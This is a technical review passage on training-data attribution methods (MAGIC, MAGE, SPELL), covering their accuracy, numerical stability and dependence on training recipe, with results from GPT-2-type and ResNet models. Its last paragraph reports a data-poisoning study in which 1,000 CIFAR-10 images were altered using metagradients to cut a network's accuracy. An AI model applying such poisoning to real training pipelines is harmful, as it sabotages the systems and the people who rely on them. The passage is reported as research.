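Ilyas and Engstrom's tests on language models involved fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on GPT-2-type models trained from scratch, half on web text and half on synthetic arithmetic. The training arithmetic had multiplication followed by addition, and the models were tested on 200 problems with addition followed by multiplication.

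Attribution over the full run failed. The smaller model, with 86 million parameters, trained for 30,518 steps, and the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step of the backward pass. Over the whole run it grew by a factor of at least 10⁵². The largest single-precision number is about 3 × 10³⁸, so 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the size of the derivative at each step made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.17 and 0.22 for two seeds, which is statistically no better than chance.

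Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues continued training the larger model, which has 152 million parameters, from four checkpoints for 100 steps each and attributed only those steps. They removed a random 1% of the text blocks, retrained, and repeated this 48 times per checkpoint. The median LDS was 0.99 at three checkpoints and 0.86 at the other, where the model had just begun to solve the test problems. Comparing gradients at a single checkpoint, without following the training steps, gave LDS values of 0.13 and 0.21 on two training windows for models of this size.

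For the smaller model, the results depended heavily on the training settings:

| Stretch of training | LDS |
|---|---|
| 25 steps of 512 blocks | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 100 steps of 128 blocks | 0.85 |
| 100 steps of 256 blocks | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 steps of 256 blocks | 0.28 |
| 400 steps of 256 blocks | −0.08 |

Batches of 64 blocks gave an LDS of only 0.08, but Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues changed the number of steps along with the batch size, so their separate effects are unclear. Overflow probably doesn't explain the failure at 400 steps, because at the growth rate of the full run, the derivative would grow only about sixfold over those steps.

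The optimizer also affects how well attributions predict retraining. Adam divides each parameter's step by √v, where v is a running average of its squared gradients. The slope of √v is 1/(2√v), which is 500,000 when v = 10⁻¹². Adding 10⁻⁶ to v inside the square root reduces the slope to about 500. Over short stretches of training, the LDS reached 0.96 with this constant, but the scores were not finite without it. With a constant of 10⁻⁴ or more throughout training, the model learned no arithmetic. No tested setting let the model learn arithmetic and also kept the scores stable for the full run.

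A training recipe that gives good attributions for fine-tuning may fail over a long training run, and making training smooth enough to prevent this may stop the model from learning the skill under study. Checking each new recipe and training length takes a few dozen retrainings.

### Scoring many test examples at once

Chen and colleagues reduce the computation needed to score many test examples. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can differentiate any weighted sum of test losses as easily as a single loss. With 500 test examples, they might score 50 such sums and estimate each example's scores from the closest combination of those sums.

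Finding the closest combination requires the inner product of each mixture's scores with the unknown scores of each test example. Gunn had observed that a forward pass through training can supply such inner products. For each mixture, the pass tracks how the final parameters would move if the weights on the training examples shifted in proportion to the mixture's scores. Multiplying this movement by each test example's gradient gives the inner products.

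They offer two methods for choosing the mixtures, MAGE and SPELL. MAGE minimizes the total squared error, so it concentrates on test examples with large scores. SPELL weights every test example equally, as the LDS does. The choice matters because score sizes on CIFAR-10 differed by more than eight orders of magnitude. For 1,000 test images and 500 backward passes, MAGE's overall relative error was 0.45%, but its average error per image was 45%.

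For 500 test examples, SPELL's LDS was:

| Model and share removed | 50 passes | 100 passes | MAGIC, 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, 1% | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-9, 5% | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Language model, 1% | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |
| Language model, 5% | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.996 |

SPELL beat the other practical ways of choosing mixtures but lost most of MAGIC's accuracy. If the 500 sets of scores were equal in size and had nothing in common, 50 mixtures would capture a tenth of each set's squared length, and the estimates would correlate with the full scores at about √0.1, or 0.32. SPELL's results are not far above this, so different test examples seem to share little structure that a better choice of mixtures could exploit.

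Fifty backward passes also take as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs, not counting the forward passes. TRAK reached an LDS of 0.41 on CIFAR-10 with 100 trained models, although it predicted a different kind of retraining. Chen and colleagues don't compare their methods with TRAK, so it is unclear whether SPELL is a better use of that much computation.

### One run, with a recipe chosen in advance

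MAGIC's scores apply to a single training run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same text blocks in runs that differed only in batch size, optimizer or the constant in Adam, and the correlations between the rankings were between −0.01 and 0.09. Rankings from runs with different seeds agreed no better. A block with a large effect in one run may therefore have little effect in another.

Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over many seeds would give the average effect of a removal, but this could take many runs. If scores from different seeds have a correlation of 0.05, the average of about 80 runs has a correlation of 0.9 with the true average, and each run needs its own backward pass for every test example.

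Patterns across types of data were more stable. When the 152-million-parameter model began to solve the test problems, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts each made up more than twice their expected share of both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%. Similar patterns appeared in other runs. After retraining for eight epochs without any of the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 when the same number of random blocks was removed instead. Removing the arithmetic facts reduced the number to 126.

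These scores also require choosing a suitable recipe before training, so the method cannot explain an existing model trained with an unsuitable one. Ilyas and Engstrom partly worked around this by training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the initialization. The scores then leave out whatever the model learned from the data in those first steps.

The combined effect of deliberately damaging changes to a group of training images can carry over from a metasmooth recipe to a standard one, though single-example scores may not. Engstrom and colleagues used derivatives from their metasmooth recipe to alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, aiming to make the trained network as inaccurate as possible. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78% under that recipe, and from 92.8% to 82.6% under a standard one.
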